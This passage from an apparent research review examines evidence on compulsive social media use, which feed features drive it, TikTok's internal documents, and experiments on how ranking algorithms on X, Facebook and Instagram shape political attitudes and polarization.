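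That is 31% of the 153 minutes. If the limits removed only part of people's self-control problems, the true share is higher. However, the model predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The 31% also includes time in web browsers as well as on social media. The participants were volunteers, and they followed instructions in the surveys to set limits that matched their own ideal use. The study did not cover TikTok, and short videos have since spread to most of the apps it did cover.

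Individuals differ widely from this average. In a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They value the loss at about 22 cents per person per day, which looks modest for a typical user. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

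Because the researchers assigned the limits at random, the fall in use is good evidence that many people were using these apps more than they wanted to. It doesn't show which part of an app causes the overuse, since a limit blocks the ranked feed, the notifications and the messages from friends at once.

### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour in adolescents

Hours of use and loss of control can be linked to mental health in different ways. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (*JAMA*, a medical journal, 2025) followed 4,285 American children from an average age of 10. The children answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games two, three and four years later, and the researchers grouped the children by how their answers changed.

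Children whose addictive use of social media kept rising were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose use stayed low (confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). If 5 in 100 children in the low group showed such behaviour, about 11 in 100 in the rising group would. For children whose addictive use climbed to a high peak, the ratio was 2.39. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with suicidal behaviour.

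Nearly a third of the children had addictive use of social media or phones that increased from age 11. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth*, the groups describe relative levels of addictive use, so this figure isn't the share of children who were addicted.

This was an observational study, so the distress may have come before the addictive use, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. High addictive use of video games was also associated with suicidal behaviour and thoughts, which makes it hard to blame social media feeds in particular. The screen-time result concerns use at about age 10, so it doesn't show whether spending many hours on social media at 13 is harmful.

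The results still give doctors and parents a reason to ask whether a child can stop using social media, as well as how long the child spends online. A child in distress may need help whether the distress or the compulsive use came first.

### The dispute over the word

Those who favour the word "addiction" point out that some users report the same problems as people with recognised addictions. They try to cut down and relapse, they feel anxious without their phones, and their work or sleep suffers. Allcott and colleagues argue that the features of gambling disorder (persistent use despite harm and difficulty with control) closely match what economists call habit formation and self-control problems. In their baseline survey, which asked about phones in general, 41% of participants often or always had at least one symptom of withdrawal, relapse or conflict. But having one symptom is a loose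 standard, and each symptom applied to only 11% of participants on average.

Psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think the word "addiction" misleads most people who apply it to themselves. They surveyed 1,204 American adults in two studies, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* (2025). In the first, they asked 380 people who used Instagram at least monthly about symptoms of addiction, such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life, and about how mindlessly they used the app. People tended to overestimate how addicted they were, and for most, habit explained excessive use better than addiction.

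In the other study, on the effects of the label, people who thought of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more, according to Nature Asia (2025). Anderson and Wood suggest that journalists and policymakers should use the term more selectively. Their concern is plausible, since someone who believes they have an illness may see little point in moving an app off the home screen. But the reported results concern people's perceptions, not whether they scrolled more.

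Some evidence also suggests that recognising a problem helps. In the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, both the bonus and the limits had effects two to three times larger on an index of survey outcomes, such as addictive behaviour and wellbeing, among people who had scored higher for addiction at the start. These people had not given up on controlling their use, at least when they were given an effective tool.

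"Compulsive use" is a safer term than "addiction" for most of what these researchers have measured, because it covers failed attempts to cut down without implying a diagnosis. "Addiction" may well be accurate for a small group whose lives are seriously disrupted, but nobody can say how large that group is until clinicians agree on criteria. Calling other users' behaviour a habit doesn't clear the platforms of responsibility, since they design many of the cues that trigger it.

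## Which features of a feed produce compulsive use?

Researchers and critics mostly blame compulsive use on five features of social media: unpredictable rewards, likes, the lack of stopping points, notifications, and recommendations that fit the user better over time. Most apps combine all five, and the European Commission treated several together in its finding on TikTok's addictive design. Few experiments measure compulsive use itself. Most measure how long people stay, which can increase without any loss of control, or how much control people feel they have.

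### Unpredictable rewards and likes

The idea that unpredictable rewards are hard to resist comes from animal experiments. The psychologist B. F. Skinner put animals in a box with a lever that released food. Animals that got food only after an unpredictable number of presses kept pressing long after the food stopped, while those that got food every time gave up sooner. Feeds, like slot machines, give rewards unpredictably. The next swipe may bring a dull video or a wonderful one, and nobody knows how many likes a new post will get. Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025) links surprise to addiction, along with two other design qualities, ease and accuracy.

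Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post the way animals press levers. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting delays the next likes. In a simple version of their model, the cost of leaving a gap of t days between posts is:

cost = C/t + R × t

Here C is the effort of posting and R is the average rate of likes the user expects. The best gap between posts is t = √(C/R). If C is 16 and R is 1, the best gap is four days, and if R rises to 4, it shrinks to two. Users learn R from experience, raising their estimate when a post gets more likes than expected and lowering it when one gets fewer.

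For about 70% of 2,039 Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Gaps between posts were about 18% (eight hours) shorter when the user's expected rate of likes was high. On three forums about fashion and gardening, the gaps were 8% to 18% shorter.

To test whether likes affect how often people post, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and gave them likes that supposedly came from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This effect was modest, given that the average number of likes differed by about a factor of three (4.5 versus 14.5).

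The experiment doesn't test the comparison with slot machines, because only the average number of likes changed between its two halves. The number varied over a range of ten in both, so the likes were equally unpredictable throughout. The experiment also concerns posting, and someone can scroll for hours without posting anything.

A newer model gives habit a larger role. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven explanations of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best one combined reward learning with habit, defined as repeating one's recent pace of posting whatever the response. It also fitted the data better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often relied somewhat more on habit, while younger people and women responded more to likes. If this is right, hiding likes would slow the most frequent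 posters less than occasional ones. Turner and colleagues found no link between wellbeing and how much people relied on habit or responded to likes.

### Does each video give a "hit of dopamine"?

A popular explanation, which Scientific American has reported, is that likes and endless feeds trigger a rush of dopamine that some users keep chasing. Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. In the leading theory of reward learning, dopamine cells respond to the difference between what someone gets and what they expected:

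prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a viewer expects a video worth 5 on some scale of enjoyment. A video worth 8 gives an error of +3 and a burst of activity in the cells. One worth 5 gives an error of zero, and one worth 2 gives an error of −3, which makes the cells less active than usual. On this theory, a feed in which every video was exactly as good as expected would produce no bursts, however much the viewer enjoyed it.

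The brain scans that people cite for the popular claim about dopamine use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen rather than dopamine. In the best-known comparison, researchers showed 30 TikTok users videos from their own recommendations and videos that TikTok recommends to new users. According to *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, the personalised videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that other researchers have linked to thinking about oneself. *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* reports a similar test. Clips chosen by TikTok's algorithm activated two regions that the researchers had linked to motivation in animals, along with areas for vision and attention, but randomly assembled clips activated similar areas.

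Some papers claim more than brain scans can show. *The Impact of Bullying Victimization on Short Video Addiction in Adolescents* says that personalised videos trigger dopamine pathways because they activate the ventral tegmental area, a region rich in dopamine cells. *Research Insights on ‘Problematic Use of Short Video’* reports that when problematic users watch personalised videos, they show high activity in this region and lower activity in regions that support self-control. These findings fit with the videos being rewarding, but activity in a region doesn't reveal which of its cells are active, and heavy users may differ from other people for many reasons.

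Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about the brain mechanisms involved. They also note that the brain processes likes in much the same way as food or money. Dopamine is probably involved in learning to use social media, but it is also involved in learning where to find food, so its role does little to explain why some people can't stop using social media.

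### Removing the stopping points

The end of a chapter or a television episode gives people a moment to decide whether to continue. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove that moment. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, the reflective self decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self loses interest, and a stopping point would give it another chance to do so.

The clearest measurement of autoplay's effect on viewing time comes from Netflix, which is not social media. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American adults who had been watching about 50 minutes a day, in sessions averaging 56 minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Viewing rose in both groups, probably because participants knew researchers were studying their viewing, but the group without autoplay ended up watching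 21 minutes a day less than the other group, in sessions 17.6 minutes shorter.

Without autoplay, the gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. That is far too little to explain the 17-minute drop in viewing, so people must have been stopping earlier. They may not have noticed autoplay's influence before the experiment, when 95% of participants agreed that they controlled how long they spent on Netflix.

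These effects are large, but they come from a small sample and may not apply to short videos. Netflix viewers spent 86% of their time on series, where one more episode can add most of an hour. On TikTok, one more video might add 20 seconds, and the viewer usually has to swipe to get it.

*Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested autoplay and infinite scroll separately on TikTok's website. Twenty people, with an average age of 24, used their own feeds in four versions. In some versions, they had to tap to play each video, and in some, the feed paused after a fixed number of videos until they chose to load more. After each session, they completed a questionnaire about how much control they had felt and guessed how long they had been scrolling.

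| Version of the feed | Sense of control | Overestimate of session length |
|---|---|---|
| Normal TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Pauses in scrolling | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Having to tap to play each video raised people's sense of control by about 0.7 standard deviations, while the effect of pauses in scrolling was small enough to be due to chance. Tapping before every video is a bigger nuisance than an occasional pause, so this doesn't prove that autoplay matters more than infinite scroll. Participants preferred the pauses, and some said they opened TikTok to get absorbed. A researcher ended each session after 4 to 12 minutes, so the experiment couldn't show whether either change made people leave earlier.

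Users blame both the interface and the ranking. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* and found that autoplay and recommendations did most to undermine their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it.

### Notifications

Notifications are among the cues that can trigger habitual checking, so people are often advised to turn them off. *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 205 people whose phone use was recorded. A week without notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they spent on them. People felt that their checking was less habitual, but they were more afraid of missing out.

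A week may be too short for an old habit to fade, and the trial doesn't show whether notifications help to build the habit. Longer tests by Meta also suggest that many notifications do little to increase use. By the end of a year-long Facebook experiment, people who received fewer notifications were using it more, according to a Meta post quoted in *Notifications* (2023). On Instagram, Meta (2022) began choosing notifications by how much each would change a user's activity. It sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

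Notifications also depend partly on ranking. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, the system predicts, among other things, how likely a person is to open the app after receiving a notification. The average effect of notifications may therefore understate the effect of the few that the system sends at the right moment.

### Recommendations that improve with use

Better recommendations should lengthen sessions because each good video makes the user more likely to watch another. Even a small improvement can have a large effect. Raising the chance that a user continues after each item from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average session, from 10 items to 20. Longer sessions also give the system more data, which can improve its predictions.

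*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 2.65 million videos from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated, and found that feeds became more individual over time instead of converging on whatever was trending. But the feeds did not respond immediately to what someone had just done, and users liked seeing the topics change.

The same researchers also had 68 people use TikTok for two ten-minute sessions each. In one session, a browser extension secretly removed a few videos at random, and people rated that session as worse. This suggests that the sequence matters as well as the individual videos, but the sessions had a fixed length, so the ratings don't show whether people would have left sooner.

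The best figures on how recommendations affect use again come from Netflix. In the experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), about two months of improvements to the recommendations led people to watch on 0.21% more days. The paper also cites an estimate that returning to the main type of algorithm used ten years ago would cut viewing days by 4%.

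Those numbers are small, but they come from comparing one personalised system with another, not with one that recommends the same things to everyone. They also count days with any viewing, not hours watched. And Netflix users can search for a series they have heard about, whereas people on TikTok mostly watch whatever comes next, so personalisation could easily matter more there.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, recruited 1,810 Facebook users and removed personalisation only from advertisements, replacing targeted ones with untargeted ones for some participants. Clicks on advertisements fell sharply, and engagement with Facebook also fell in the long run. Hiding 82% of advertisements raised time on Facebook by only 6%. How well advertisements fit people therefore has some effect on how much they use Facebook, though advertisements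 are a small part of why they use it.

### TikTok's internal documents

In October 2024, after an investigation by 14 attorneys general, American states sued TikTok, accusing it of designing the app to addict young people. Kentucky tried to redact the quotations from internal documents in its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), a report for the American public radio network NPR, described the redacted passages.

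The most widely repeated claim, that people can become addicted to TikTok in 35 minutes, comes from a calculation by the state of Kentucky. According to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok had identified a "habit moment", which a new user reached by watching at least 260 videos in the first week. Kentucky's lawyers noted that some videos last only eight seconds, and 260 of those take just under 35 minutes. At 20 seconds each, they would take nearly an hour and a half, which a user could spread over seven days.

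TikTok presented the 260-video figure internally as part of its work on keeping users. The figure may reflect how much people already like the app, since someone who watches 260 videos in a week is likely to come back anyway. So it's weak evidence about how fast a habit forms and no evidence about addiction.

According to the complaint against TikTok, the company's own research found that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including greater anxiety and losses of memory and empathy. The company also knew that such use interfered with sleep, school and relationships. One document stated that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time". The mental health findings are correlations, and the problems may have come before the compulsive use, but TikTok still had reason to worry about its youngest users.

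TikTok's main response was a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's test, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. TikTok released the tool anyway. One of TikTok's measures of the tool's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote: "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (ABC News) reports that the company planned to reconsider the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. An executive approved the tool only on condition that it had minimal impact on TikTok's "core metrics", according to the complaint as reported by the Manila Bulletin (2024).

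TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also pointed to safeguards that TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including the default time limits. The objection about selective quotation is reasonable in principle, since the public has seen mainly the state's selection and summaries. But the time limits are an unconvincing defence unless TikTok can show that they worked better than its own test suggested.

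Other prompts have worked much better. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2025) tested an app that interrupted young people when they opened social media, in one version at every fifth opening. Their daily time on social media fell by 40%, with stronger effects among heavy users and those with less self-control. TikTok's prompt came after an hour of watching, and people could dismiss it. The two tests involved different people and tools, but the Danish result is good evidence that prompts can reduce teenagers' use.

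### Ranking or interface?

One TikTok executive, quoted in the complaint, thought that children watched because of the power of the algorithm, and worried that it kept them from sleeping, eating and "looking at someone in the eyes". Some experiments suggest that content matters even when the interface stays the same. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent 9% less time on Facebook, although they could still scroll endlessly. People also use an app less when researchers switch them to a chronological feed, though this removes strangers' posts as well as the ranking. The Netflix experiment, in contrast, changed only autoplay and had a large effect.

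No percentage split follows from these results, because they come from different services and use different measures. A split may not even exist. Suppose an experiment gave these average minutes of use per day (the numbers are invented):

| | Feed with stopping points | Endless feed with autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Same popular videos for everyone | 40 | 50 |
| Personalised videos | 55 | 90 |

Personalisation alone adds 15 minutes of use and the endless feed alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so half of the increase arises only from the combination. Removing personalisation from the full app would cut use by 40 minutes, and removing the endless feed would cut it by 35. One lawyer could therefore correctly blame the ranking for 40 of the 50 extra minutes and another could correctly blame the interface for 35, because both figures include the 25 minutes that require both features.

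To find the real numbers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the four versions, using the same pool of videos in each. The trial should last for months, since habits take time to form and fade. It should also record how long people meant to stay and whether they tried to cut down, because 90 minutes that someone planned to spend is not compulsive use.

Parts of this design already exist. Monge Roffarello and De Luca varied the interface without changing the recommendations. *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a video platform that can change how the next video is picked while keeping the interface and the pool of videos constant, and reports a small study using it. MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment* alters the recommendations that volunteers see on YouTube and records how they respond. Outside researchers mostly have to work through browsers, because changing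 a phone app is technically difficult. TikTok, Meta and YouTube could run all four versions on phones as an ordinary A/B test.

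## Do feeds distort what people believe about politics and about each other?

People judge what others think about politics partly from what they see others post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, cite research showing that a minority of politically extreme users write most of the political content people see on social media. The ranking algorithm then filters those posts further.

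In an invented network of 100 people, 10 are hostile to the other political side and post ten times a day, while the other 90 post once a day. The hostile members write 100 of the 190 daily posts, so their posts would make up 53% of a chronological feed. If a ranked feed is twice as likely to show a hostile post as any other, the hostile share rises to 200/290, or 69%. Someone who judged the network by either feed would think most of its members were hostile. In this example, the difference in how often people post causes more of the distortion than the ranking does.

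Attention on X is very unequal. In the 40 million tweets about the 2024 American election used in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the average tweet got more than 2,000 views, but the median one got 17 views and no likes. The ranked feed favours posts that are already popular. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts from users' ranked and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one.

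Hostile posts are good at attracting this kind of attention. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew particularly many comments and reactions, especially angry ones. They suggest that Facebook's 2018 formula, which rewarded comments and reactions, may have favoured such posts. Users also select some of this content themselves. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes a study by Zimmerman and colleagues in which Twitter users were drawn to repost relatively extreme people on their own side. Twitter's ranking adds to this effect. The audit by Milli and colleagues showed that it selected more hostile tweets than a chronological feed did.

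### Do people overestimate each other's anger?

Brady and his co-authors tested whether readers correctly judge how angry people are when they tweet. In 2020, their software picked out tweets about contentious subjects in American politics, such as Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the Supreme Court. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, the researchers messaged the writer to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it. A separate group of Democrats and Republicans then read the tweets and guessed the writers' answers.

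In all three of these studies, readers overestimated outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was about 0.2, so political use accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in how much readers overestimated outrage.

Readers may see too much anger in text because it carries no tone of voice. Authors may also express more outrage than they feel, because outrage earns likes and signals loyalty to their side. The researchers couldn't fully separate these explanations, though readers' habits predicted the gap between perceived and felt outrage better than authors' characteristics did.

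Two further experiments tested whether these errors add up. The researchers built one mock feed from tweets whose outrage readers had greatly overestimated, and another from tweets readers had judged more accurately. The people who wrote the tweets had reported the same average outrage in both feeds. People who saw the overestimated tweets rated the network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. They also thought angry posts were more acceptable there. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), they guessed that the network's members would rate the other political side at 16, while people who saw the more accurately judged tweets guessed 48.

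*A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that some observations in the original paper's first three studies had been duplicated by mistake. The results held after Carriere corrected this.

The differences between the mock feeds are partly built into the design. Earlier readers had rated the tweets in one feed as angrier, so new readers were bound to find that feed angrier too. A smaller but more informative result is that people rated the network's outrage at 5.8, although readers who saw the same tweets one at a time gave them an average of only 5.3. The people rating the network seem to have given the angriest tweets extra weight.

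Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the group thinks. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue in a 2024 review, *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, that social media produces it by making extreme views look normal. Brady and colleagues suggest that moderate people may keep quiet if they believe they are outnumbered, or may exaggerate their anger to fit in. Either response would make the feed even less representative and could reinforce the misjudgment.

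The mock feeds did not use a ranking algorithm, but a later experiment that Brady worked on did. According to Northwestern University, an engagement-based feed led users to see their network as more hostile to the other party and to underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. A feed that reduced the influence of extreme users helped users judge other people's standards more accurately. This is good evidence that ranking can distort what people believe about each other. However, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, so the experiment did not show users copying the hostility they saw.

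There is also some evidence that political activity online corrects mistaken beliefs. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* reports a study by Lees and colleagues that surveyed the same people repeatedly during the 2020 American election. How active people were on social media did not predict their beliefs about how much the other party hated them, but those beliefs became more accurate among people who began posting more about politics. The study did not assign anyone to post more, so something else, such as a growing interest in the election, may explain the improvement.

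### Does ranking on X favour misinformation?

A feed can also mislead people by showing them false claims. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* investigates whether the way ranking formulas add up predictions helps misinformation spread. The study used a simplified copy of Twitter's 2023 ranking system to simulate how posts from the 2024 election would spread under different formulas. Checking every claim wasn't possible, so the study labelled posts by the websites they linked to, using a published list of unreliable sites and its own list of mainstream news outlets.

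On X, posts linking to unreliable sites averaged about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream news. Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to unreliable sites also drew a smaller share of replies and a larger share of reposts and quotations. Replies made up 33% of these three types of response for unreliable sites, compared with 46% for mainstream news.

A formula that adds up weighted predictions lets quick reactions make up for missing replies. Suppose post A has a 0.30 chance of a repost, a 0.60 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. For post B, the chances are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.04. Under the 2023 weights (1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply), the scores are:

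A = 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.135 = 0.735

B = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.74

The two posts rank almost level, although B is four times as likely to get a reply.

Changing the weights did little to help. Of the 2,083 combinations the researchers tried, about three-quarters gave unreliable sources more exposure relative to mainstream ones. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. A rule that lowered a post's whole score when the system predicted few replies and quotations worked better. At the stricter settings, it cut unreliable sources' share of exposure by 5% to 8%, with no loss of engagement in the simulation.

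The rule didn't target false claims, however. The researchers had an AI model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the rule demoted the misleading posts no more than the others. It would have demoted posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks, slightly less than similar posts without notes, because the posts with notes depended less on quick reactions.

The study also treats replies as "thoughtful" because they take more effort than likes. But a reply can be an insult, and Rathje and his co-authors found that hostile posts tend to draw comments. A formula that requires replies might therefore show people fewer links to unreliable sites but more arguments. Because the study simulated exposure, it can't show whether anyone came to believe something false.

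### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have changed people's feeds to test how ranking affects their own attitudes. In the largest of these experiments, academics worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues reported it in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* More than 20,000 users of each platform took part. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranked one.

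The chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. People also spent much less time on both platforms. But according to Gauthier and colleagues' account of the experiment, the feed had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. The measures included affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

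In this study, the ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources, which appears to conflict with the idea that engagement ranking spreads misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) challenged this finding in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit untrustworthy news. People in the comparison group may therefore have seen less of it than the ranked feed usually showed.

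One reply is that the comparison was still fair because people were randomly assigned to feeds during the same election. The experiment therefore correctly measured the effects of the ranking Facebook used in those months, but it doesn't show that the results apply to Facebook's ordinary ranking. The criticism most weakens the finding on untrustworthy sources. It matters less for the findings on attitudes, though the ordinary ranking might have had an effect that the emergency version did not.

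### Switching it on at X

The Meta experiment took people off a ranked feed they had been using. If the ranking had already changed their views, removing it might not change them back. To test this, researchers needed people who had been avoiding ranked feeds, and X had many because users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

In July 2023, Gauthier and his co-authors recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final survey, which 4,965 people completed, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. These were the results for each group, in per cent:

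| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
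| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who stayed on the chronological feed had the lowest figure on all five measures. Those who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to the people who had used it all along, while those who left it hardly changed.

Switching the ranking on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also moved an index of all the policy and current-events questions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. Switching the ranking off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

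Neither switch affected a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarization. The ranked feed therefore seems to have changed people's opinions on current issues, but not which party they supported or how they felt about the other one.

Switching to the ranked feed also increased engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations. Among people who switched away from it, engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

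The researchers used a browser extension, which some participants had installed, to see what the ranking promoted, and a language model to label the posts. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%, and entertainment accounts' share also rose. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Both feeds still contained roughly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so the ranking favoured conservative posts only relative to the chronological feed.

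### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is which accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows posts by strangers, including political activists, and some users start to follow them. The activists' posts then also appear in the chronological feed, so these users keep seeing many of the same people after they switch the ranking off.

The accounts of 2,387 participants fit this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who switched away from it did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of those who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the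 chronological setting.

This may also explain why quitting a platform can have political effects when switching to a chronological feed does not, since quitting also removes the accounts people follow. In one experiment, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported votes for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

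The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. The results held after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but the adjustment can't account for unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees, which might change how people react to a ranked feed.

The explanation is also based on fairly small samples. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the researchers could see the accounts followed by 556 of them. The effect on attitudes appeared to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

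### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes the number of news reports, jokes, arguments and strangers' posts at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign, in the weeks around Joe Biden's withdrawal and the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

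A browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

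After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. "We didn't remove anything," co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*. In a parallel experiment, the extension added flagged posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to fit the reader's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

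Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment:

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 points | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the two experiments used separate groups of people and produced effects in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. In these surveys, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when the extension moved hostile posts down, and about 5 points angrier when it added more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and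 Republicans.

Accounts of the effect on use differ. The 2024 version found no significant change in visits, time on X, or the rate at which people liked and reposted what they saw. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which describes the version published in *Science*, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but were slightly more likely to engage with the posts they did see. Any loss to the platform was therefore probably small, but a company that ranks for engagement would still have a reason to avoid the change.

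### How the results fit together

Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that leaving a ranked feed changed people's political attitudes, though Gauthier and colleagues found that joining one can change opinions on current issues. Neither experiment affected affective polarization, so it is unclear why Piccardi and colleagues could change how people felt about the other party in a single week.

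Part of the answer may be that they changed people's exposure to hostility much more. In an early version of the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, 46% of the ranked political tweets were hostile to the other side, compared with 38% of the chronological ones. By that measure, switching to a chronological feed would cut hostile tweets by only about 17%. If warmth rises in proportion to the cut, the effect would be:

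2.1 × 17/91 ≈ 0.4 points

An effect that small would be hard to detect. Piccardi and colleagues designed their own experiments to detect effects of about 2 points.

In the experiment that added hostile posts, however, a 23% increase lowered warmth by 2.5 points, which suggests that a 17% change would shift it by about 1.8 points. The added posts may have had unusually strong effects because they were especially hostile and fitted the reader's own politics. Until someone tests several levels of exposure on the same platform, the size of the change can explain only part of the difference.

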